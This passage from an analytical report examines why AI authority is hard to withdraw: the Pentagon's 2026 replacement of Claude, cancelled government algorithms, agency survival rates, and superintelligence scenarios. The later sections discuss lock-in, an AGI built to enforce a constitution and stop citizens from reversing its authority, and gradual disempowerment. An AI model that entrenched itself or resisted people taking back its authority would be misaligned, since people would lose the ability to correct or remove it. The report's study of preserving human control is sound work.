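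Each layer of command used up some of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order, less than a page long, on 21 May, when 131 days remained. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, telling them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Contractors who first heard from that letter had less than eight weeks to remove them.

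Commanders could ask for more time only if a critical activity had "no viable alternative", and only Davies could approve it. Under the March memo, they also had to start with the systems that support the most critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

Contractors could find it difficult to tell where their software used Claude. A company may never have been told that a program it bought from one firm sends some requests to another firm's model. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that companies would also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The Pentagon at first barred contractors from all business with Anthropic but later limited the ban to their work on defence contracts, so they had much less to search.

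### Rebuilding what surrounded the model

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American that it was simple to take out one model and install another. It was slower to get the new model approved and to adapt everything people had built around the old one.

The largest known example was Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks). Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of the software, according to a Reuters story of 19 March carried by Air Force Times. Military developers elsewhere had built their own AI agents to search large amounts of data and expected to lose them.

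A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. Suppose an analyst has spent months refining an instruction that makes Claude list every source that contradicts a report. Given the same instruction, a new model might list only the three most important ones, and the analyst would have to notice the omission before rewriting the instruction to fix it.

Users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn therefore expected a slightly higher risk early on that people would trust the new system too much. This risk wouldn't appear in any budget, and it is greatest for the people who had learned to use Claude best.

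The new models also needed security approval. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the military software company RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

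### Who left quickly and who waited

McNamee reported that several defence technology companies dropped Claude within days, while the military went on using it in Maven. A company that depends on defence contracts would risk far more by keeping Claude than it would lose by switching. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude as part of Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*.

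Others delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

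An agency could reasonably wait for a settlement, for the same reason that Dixit's firms put off expensive decisions. Suppose replacing Claude would cost an agency $2 million, and it thinks there is a 40% chance of a settlement before the deadline. Waiting saves it $800,000 on average, but if no settlement comes, it has to do the same work in less time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the rush would add less than about $1.3 million to the cost. The order was also less convincing because the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. The California court quoted the Pentagon as telling the company "we are very close here".

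For a while, people went back to doing some of Claude's work. An official told Reuters that staff were now doing some tasks by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, including searches of large datasets that Claude used to run. This small-scale withdrawal happened because the Pentagon had told people to stop using one model before it had approved another. The official called the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

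### Faster than the forecasts

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 31 August, after months of security testing, it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list of tools for unclassified work (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok then joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

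On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" on the classified side. He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 5 October, a little more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement, officials had declared that the military had stopped using Claude.

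The BBC's sources said Maven was still using Claude long after Michael's account implies it had stopped. Both accounts could be true if Palantir moved Maven's main functions to new models in early summer while some older workflows kept using Claude. Michael also had an interest in describing the change as quick and easy, and he didn't define the 90%. It could be a share of systems, users or requests, and the remaining 10% could include the hardest cases.

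Even so, the move took roughly half the time Saunders had forecast. One likely reason is that the forecast was for replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. Other suppliers had also begun preparing early. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The order also came from the president and the defense secretary, so staff had a strong incentive to speed up approvals. It isn't clear whether security reviewers did the usual checks faster or did fewer of them. If they did fewer, the military moved faster partly by taking on more risk.

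The deadline also helped. Without one, each office could have waited for a better model or for somebody else to solve the problems first. The Post Office, by contrast, has been trying to leave Horizon for years and has repeatedly extended the old contract.

### Preference, complements and competition

Many users resisted the change because they thought Claude was better. In February an official conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. People who would still choose Claude if they were starting from scratch are not locked in, although losing it is one of the downsides of reversal.

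Leaders and users were also weighing different things. Hegseth wanted a model without restrictions on its military use. An analyst summarising reports would never notice that benefit but had to put up with the inconvenience of switching. Leaders thought the alternative was better by enough to justify that inconvenience, while many users thought it was worse.

The preference for Claude may not have lasted. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending the decision and relaying other people's opinions, and he was comparing new models with the version of Claude that the military had been using. But models improved quickly between March and September, so a gap that made leaving painful in spring could well have closed by autumn. Lock-in that comes from an organisation's own workflows does not ease with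 time in this way.

Complements explain most of the rest of the delay, because people had to remake the prompts, agents and approvals made for Claude. The approvals were especially important because Claude had been the only model on the classified networks. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model from any company. If the military had approved two models in 2025, it could have moved urgent work to the second in March while it prepared others.

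Network effects were weak. The Marines could stop using Claude without waiting for the Army, because a summary is readable whichever model wrote it. Sunk investment doesn't seem to have mattered much either. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million and cancelled it less than a year later.

Many people defended Claude, but they had little power because staff could lose their jobs for disobeying and contractors could lose their contracts. Palantir's Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion, so it had a strong reason to make the new models work. A company that sells the software around an AI model can gain from keeping AI in use while caring much less about whose model it is. If the military had decided that people should do Maven's analysis by hand, Palantir might have been the strongest opponent of the change.

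### Work passed to other models

The military never tried to use less AI. In his memo of 9 January, Hegseth had asked for models without usage restrictions, and the Pentagon was introducing several new ones as it removed Claude. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The case is therefore good evidence that a determined organisation can replace one AI model with another in about seven months, but weak evidence about withdrawing authority from AI, except for the tasks that people did in spreadsheets for a time.

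Withdrawal would have required many more people. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The government systems already included some AI, but they didn't let the official build agents or connect AI to an email inbox. As a rough illustration, if doing an analysis by hand also took 12 times as long, an office of 100 analysts would need 1,200 to keep up. It could not hire and train the other 1,100 in six months, and if it kept only its 100 analysts, it would have to study far fewer reports.

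The same mechanisms now make it harder for the Pentagon to return to Claude. Palantir has rebuilt parts of Maven around other models, and users have learned how those models behave. Even if Anthropic wins its remaining case, the Pentagon will be free to keep its new suppliers, and returning to Claude would mean paying for another change. The Pentagon may still be somewhat freer to switch models than before, because it now uses several and has practised moving between them.

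### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the models were back on 1 July.

A 19-day interruption is a different test from a permanent ban, because a customer with a working alternative can use it for three weeks and then return without retraining anyone. Anthropic's older models also remained available, so the easiest substitute for a withdrawn Claude model may have been another Claude model. A customer with no substitute would have found out how long its staff could do the work themselves. If the benefits agency's system had stopped for those 19 days, the remaining caseworkers would have ended up with a backlog of almost 10,000 claims.

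The order also came without the six months' warning the military had. A sudden loss of service costs more per day than a planned one, because customers cannot test a replacement first. Organisations that want to be able to take authority back from an AI system could learn a good deal by deliberately switching it off for a day.

### Governments that cancelled algorithms

Public bodies have withdrawn many simpler automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, including some that never got beyond a pilot. Governments had used or tested them for purposes such as detecting fraud, predicting crime and identifying children at risk. Often the agency itself decided that the system didn't work well enough. Other cancellations followed lawsuits, protests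 or critical press coverage, and many had more than one cause.

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. They found a common sequence. Somebody discovers a harm, works out its cause and publicises it. Critics and the organisation then argue about what to do, and the organisation decides to stop and switches the system off. Some steps may happen several times. The sample excludes systems that organisations dropped only because they were too expensive or too inaccurate to be useful, so outside critics play a larger role in it than in Redden's.

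Both studies concentrate on why systems ended, while individual cases show more about what replaced them. In England, the pandemic forced the government to cancel school exams in 2020. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a formula to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, relying partly on each school's earlier results. When students received their A-level results on 13 August, the formula had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades. Students protested, and four days later the government gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's grade. It could act that quickly because teachers had already submitted a grade for every student.

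Australia took much longer to end its "Robodebt" scheme, which used a simple formula to identify people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The formula spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so it could produce a false debt for someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six. The person then had to prove that the debt was wrong. Complaints became widespread around the start of 2017, but the government stopped relying on income averaging alone only in November 2019, while facing a legal challenge. It later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. After the change, officials needed further evidence of a person's earnings before claiming a debt, so they again did much of the checking themselves.

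The formula was easy to switch off, but the government expected large savings from it, and admitting that the debts were unlawful meant giving the money back. The refunds grew every month the scheme continued. An organisation that relies on a faulty system may therefore become more reluctant to stop, because stopping would expose what it owes.

### Why lists of cancellations mislead

Sixty-one cancellations aren't enough to calculate how often governments cancel automated systems, because nobody knows how many systems they had. Even a complete list of cancellations would include few of the hardest cases. Suppose governments run 1,000 systems, of which 800 are easy to remove and 200 are entrenched. If they cancel 10% of the easy ones and 1% of the entrenched ones, the list will contain 80 easy cases and 2 entrenched ones. Entrenched systems make up a fifth of all systems but about 2% of the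 list, so a researcher relying on it could easily conclude that cancelling a system is usually manageable.

Lists also tend to miss systems that are dropped without publicity. If a city lets a software contract expire and buys a better product, journalists are unlikely to write about it. This omission has the opposite effect, making replacement look rarer than it is. The best remedy would be to compile a register of every system in use in a given year and check later what happened to each one.

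### How often governments close agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, checked how many of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found that 148 of them, or about 85%, had survived, a loss of about 0.3% a year.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 62% of the US agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. If they were created at a steady rate and each faced the same risk of ending every year, that risk would have been about 5% a year, or 14 times the rate in Kaufman's sample.

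Much of the difference comes from which agencies each study covered. An agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1945 would not appear in Kaufman's data, because it existed on neither of the dates he compared. Many agencies in his sample had also survived their riskiest early years by 1923. Kaufman looked mainly inside the large executive departments, while Lewis followed a wider range of agencies from their creation, including short-lived ones. The results also depend on how researchers define an ending. If the government merges two agencies, researchers may count an ending even though the same staff go on doing the same work.

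Lewis also found that agencies are more likely to end when political power passes to their opponents. The ban on Claude also had a political origin, and it suggests that an arrangement's supporters can defend it only while they have influence over the people in charge.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI systems, which usually depend on contracts that expire, while many agencies are established by statutes that Congress would have to repeal. But the comparison shows how a researcher could also get a survival rate for AI systems of 85% by starting with established systems, or 38% by including every new pilot.

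The Civil Aeronautics Board is a well-known example of an agency that did close. From 1938 it decided which US airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended its authority in stages. The board lost control of routes at the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and it closed at the beginning of 1985. Most large airlines opposed deregulation at first, but the board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, supported it.

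Congress let airlines set their own fares instead of finding another body to set them, and moved the board's remaining duties mainly to the Department of Transportation. This suggests a way to end an AI system's authority without a new system or hundreds of caseworkers. A legislature could remove the need for the decision, for example by paying a benefit to everyone over a certain age instead of assessing each person's needs. It would have to accept the cost of paying people who don't need the money.

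### The cases compared

Times in the table are measured from the event that began the change. The quickest withdrawal was the one in which people had already made the decisions themselves. Replacements took months where a single authority could order everyone to move, as the Pentagon and OpenAI could, but the mortgage market's has taken years. Like any list of completed withdrawals, the table is biased toward quick ones, since all but one of its completed cases involved a system that somebody removed or suspended within a few years.

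| Case | Trigger | Time taken | What took over | Replacement or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in the US military | Dispute over terms of use | About 7 months | Models from other companies, with some temporary work in spreadsheets | Almost entirely replacement |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Export-control order | Back after 19 days | The same models returned | Neither, as the suspension was temporary |
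| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Release of GPT-5 | About 6 months, after one reversal | Newer OpenAI models | Replacement |
| Classic FICO | Law passed in 2018 | 10 years, if the planned dates hold | Newer credit scores | Replacement |
| Horizon | False shortfalls and ageing software | Unfinished | A new supplier, then new software | Replacement of the software, with partial withdrawal of its authority over debts |
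| England's A-level formula | Student protests | 4 days | Grades that teachers had already submitted | Withdrawal |
| Robodebt | Complaints and a legal challenge | Almost 3 years | Officials checking further evidence of income | Mostly withdrawal |
| Civil Aeronautics Board (no AI) | Airline Deregulation Act | About 6 years | Airlines setting their own fares and routes | Neither, as the government stopped making the decision |

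## How the mechanisms change as AI becomes more capable

The benefits agency's AI system does one job, which 200 caseworkers used to do about as well. *Superintelligence* would be AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. If the agency's system became that capable and still stopped whenever the director told it to, switching to another AI system would probably become easier, but returning the decisions to people would become much harder.

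The remaining obstacle with such a system is what the essay *Can't we just unplug it?* calls *dependence*. People depend on a system if removing it would damage other things they value, as closing a large bank would. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly warns that superintelligent systems might become so embedded in infrastructure that people hesitate to shut them down.

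### Easier moves between AI systems

AI already shortens some software migrations, and a superintelligent system might rewrite all of an agency's connected software overnight. It could also weaken network effects by translating perfectly between AI systems' formats, so that the agency could move to a better system without waiting for other agencies to do the same.

But the agency also needs another supplier worth moving to. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that once AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. If the same is true of companies, the agency might be able to move its files to any supplier in an afternoon but find that only one has a good enough system.

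### A wider gap between the system and people

With the original system, going back to caseworkers would cost $60 million and save $4 million a year. Suppose a far more capable system is worth $50 million a year more than caseworkers, because it settles claims within a minute and rarely makes a mistake. Over ten years, going back would cost the agency $60 million for the office and $500 million in lost benefits, or $560 million in total. An agency starting afresh would also choose this system, so keeping it isn't lock-in.

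The gap can still trap people by raising the amount of harm they have to put up with. Suppose the agency discovers that the system treats one group of claimants badly. With the original system, extra harm above $2 million a year would have justified going back to caseworkers on a ten-year plan. With the more capable system, the harm would have to exceed $56 million a year. Below that, the agency is better off keeping the system and pressing the supplier for a repair, but the supplier may be in no hurry if it has no close rival.

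### Procedures that people can't operate

A very capable system might also redesign the agency's work so that only AI could do it. For example, it could replace a 300-page manual with 50,000 interacting rules that fit payments more closely to each claimant's circumstances. Another AI system could apply these rules, but caseworkers could not. The agency would have to write simpler rules before it could return the work to caseworkers, and some claimants would be worse off under them.

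Keep The Future Human lists this kind of dependence among the dangers of advanced AI, warning that people's understanding of key systems could atrophy as they rely on AI they can't fully comprehend. The problem would be worse at the benefits agency because nobody would ever have understood the 50,000 rules, so rehiring experienced caseworkers wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. The agency could avoid this by accepting only rules that its staff can apply by hand. If that reduced the system's yearly advantage from $50 million to $40 million, the agency would be paying $10 million a year to keep withdrawal possible.

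Replacing the system may also change less than people expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later AI models. If the agency trained a new system on the old one's decisions, the new system could repeat the old one's mistakes about seasonal workers, even if it came from another company.

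### When most people gain

A superintelligent system's constituency could include most of the population, whereas the original system's consisted of its supplier, some staff and the claimants with simple cases. If a government taxed AI companies' profits and spent the money on pensions, every pensioner would have a reason to keep AI in use. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their workers and other businesses that depend on them for income. Most members of such a bloc would care little about which company's system made the decisions, so they would resist withdrawing AI far more than switching to another system.

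Emotional attachment can also protect a particular system. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that attachment may create as much pressure against switching systems off as economic dependence does. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026), in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with one AI companion might object to losing it even if its successor is better.

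If a large majority voted to keep AI, that wouldn't prove they were trapped, because they might be right about what they would lose by giving it up. Their votes would be weaker evidence that they were right if few of them had ever lived without AI, because the uncertainty in Fernandez and Rodrik's model would then affect nearly everyone.

### Adoption faster than review

Shu and Wei try to explain why review falls behind as AI becomes easier to use. They define *deployment friction*, *F*, as the cost of reliably carrying out a decision divided by the cost of producing it. In their model, the number of decisions a system issues in each period grows by *αC*/*F*, where *C* is its computing budget and *α* measures efficiency. If *αC* is 1,000 and *F* is 10, the system issues 100 more decisions each period than the last. If *F* falls to 1, it issues 1,000 more with the same computing budget, and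 an office of human reviewers can't expand at that rate.

The risk of a rare accident also grows with the number of decisions. If each decision has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such decision among *N* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million, an agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year has an 18% chance of making at least one such decision that year. At 10 million decisions a year, it is almost certain to make one. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one AI system share the same faults, so in practice their errors would tend to cluster.

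Shu and Wei propose that AI should have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, no direct control of critical resources such as weapons or energy systems, and almost no power to expand its own permissions without outside approval. They present a theorem that these limits keep people in control even if nobody can prove that the AI is always right. In the proof, they give reasons why the limits would cap an AI system's control, but they only assume that the cap is lower than the control people keep.

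The first limit also applies to single decisions, so it may not keep the grant as a whole reversible. The agency can correct a wrongly refused claim on appeal, but the AI's authority to decide all 4,000 claims a week can still become too expensive to take back. Fast adoption makes this happen sooner. If the cost of going back quadrupled every year instead of doubling, the agency would have about 2.2 years to discover a serious flaw, compared with 4.3 in the earlier example.

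### AI that enforces a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim that AI-run institutions could pursue fixed goals for millions of years depends on a different mechanism, which MacAskill summarises. A dominant government first trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person, to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government then gives the AGI power over the police and armed forces, and stores copies of it in many places. Finally, whenever later AI systems have changed through learning, the government restarts the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

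*AGI and Lock-in* explains why such an institution might last. Computers can store its goals in several copies and correct random damage by majority vote. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of damage, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Many past regimes fell because a leader died or soldiers changed sides, but AI systems don't age, and loyal ones wouldn't join a coup. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they admit they can't rule out every way an AI system's goals might drift. MacAskill goes further and thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely lasting effects.

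The constitutional AGI resists change because its designers told it to. If citizens tried to return its authority to human judges, it would stop them, even if judges were ready to take over and the change cost nothing. The benefits agency's system would obey if the director revoked its authority, but managing without it would be costly. Evidence about how long a constitutional AGI could last is therefore little help in judging how hard it would be to remove a system that accepts revocation.

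MacAskill calls such cases "lock-in" even when the people in power could change the arrangement but never want to. Under this report's definition, rulers who would choose the arrangement again aren't locked in, though the people they rule may be.

Path dependence matters more in what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If it halved the risk each time, starting from 10%, its chance would be about 81% and would hardly fall after that. The argument therefore works only if each period makes the next considerably safer. Unlike the benefits agency, the government would be deliberately making itself harder to remove.

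An AI-enforced constitution could also allow some kinds of change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might resist all change except from approved sources, such as democratic votes. If voters could lawfully dismiss the AGI, it would accept their decision, but they would still face the benefits agency's problem of whether they could manage without it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence, and might even die out. This could happen without a constitution, and even if each AI system did what its designers intended. Companies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and supporters. If AI does the work, they need people less. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little reason to make sure that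 its citizens are represented. It could also use AI to influence culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise.

Imagining that any organisation could return to human labour free of charge helps show which parts of this argument involve path dependence.

| Step in the argument | Main mechanism | What free reversal would change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers because their rivals have cut costs | Competition | Little, because a company that went back would still lose customers |
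| Organisations redesign their software, jobs and training around AI | Path dependence | It would remove the obstacle |
| Governments depend less on citizens' work and taxes | Lost influence | Little, unless those in charge wanted to go back |
| AI's effect on culture makes it harder for citizens to organise | Lost influence | Little, for the same reason |
| Those who gain from AI rewrite the rules in their own favour | Path dependence through political power | Some opponents would give way, but others would still defend their gains |

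Competition is a major reason AI authority becomes harder to take back as AI grows more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those who don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those who do, which could lead to catastrophe even with aligned AI. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) treats the disruption of shutting AI down and the competitive disadvantage of a human veto as separate routes to disempowerment. The two problems also need different remedies. An international agreement to keep people in certain jobs could remove the competitive disadvantage, but companies that had already dismissed their staff would still have to rebuild their workforces.

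A strike shows how people could lose influence as AI replaces their labour. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, including $60 billion from wages. A month-long general strike would cost it $5 billion. If wages later supplied only $6 billion, the same strike would cost it $500 million, and AI would keep most services running. Workers would have lost a means of demanding that human labour be restored, even if restoring it were not expensive. That loss can become path dependent, because people with less power are less able to prevent further losses.

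### What Jedlička accepts and disputes

In August 2026, Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related scenario by Kasirzadeh. Jedlička accepts that AI could weaken people's position in the economy, culture and politics at the same time, and that some paths may end in disempowerment. Jedlička also accepts that early choices can be hard for organisations to reverse, citing Pierson's work on sunk costs, coordination and routines.

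Jedlička's main objection is that the scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who see what is happening, organise and fight back. Jedlička expects anti-AI movements to form in response to lost jobs and autonomy, and thinks that highly skilled workers may organise more effectively than nineteenth-century machine-breakers did. Even before anyone builds superintelligence, fear of it could provoke a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

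The critique also uses path dependence to argue against a single worldwide decline. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict over the width of railway tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. If political events like these can set the course of an industry, the United States, China and the European Union may follow different paths with AI. A country that kept its caseworkers could show others that people can still do the job, although it might come under pressure to adopt AI if its neighbours grew much richer.

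Jedlička shows that the scenarios leave out plausible events, but does not show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites and the Swing rioters, two of the paper's main examples, often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments with AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution. Jedlička calls the historical comparisons "mainly heuristic" and allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. The dispute therefore depends partly on timing, because opponents of AI have a better chance while governments still need their work and organisations can still manage without it.

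### Could the system arrange its own removal?

Some people think cooperative AI would largely solve these problems. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment from AI, one commenter argued that *corrigibility* would prevent it. The term generally means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, though the commenter noted that researchers define it differently. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because the danger would develop slowly, people could study it as it emerged and use powerful AI to help them respond. The essay adds that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

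A cooperative system could help the benefits agency to withdraw it by turning its 50,000 rules into a manual, training the new caseworkers and handing over one district at a time while checking their work. Suppose this cut the cost of rebuilding the office from $60 million to $10 million. Withdrawing the original system would then be worthwhile, because the agency would recover the $10 million in two and a half years. For the far more capable system, the total cost over ten years would fall by only about 9%, from $560 million to $510 million. The system's help would matter less as it became more capable, because more of the cost would come from losing its services.

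The agency could reduce that loss by keeping the system as an adviser and letting caseworkers decide. But if the system's advice were nearly always right, caseworkers might soon approve it out of habit, and the system would again hold the authority in practice.

The system could also help reduce political opposition by telling claimants how each of them would probably fare and working out how the winners might compensate the losers. But compensation works only if the winners gain more than the losers lose, which is unlikely when the system performs much better than caseworkers. The supplier would still lose its contract, and an honest forecast might strengthen the opposition by showing people what they would give up.

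Cooperative AI might be most useful when many organisations have to change together. For example, it could collect promises from 40 public bodies to reopen their telephone desks, each on condition that the others do the same. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that groups which don't trust one another could design an AI system to enforce a compromise between them. But the groups would then have given authority to another AI system designed to stop them from backing out.

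Loyal AI would also help some people more than others. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* imagines that everyone has an AI representative. Companies and governments would have them too, and could pay for more powerful ones. They could also design theirs to work together, while citizens' representatives would serve millions of people with different aims. A commenter replied that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. The essay still favours giving people representatives, but concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

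The benefits agency would get more from its system's cooperation by asking for it early, while some experienced caseworkers remained. The system could then keep an up-to-date manual that people can use, set practice cases and help the staff run one district by hand for a week each year. The agency would have to pay for this every year, even when the system worked perfectly and the money looked wasted.
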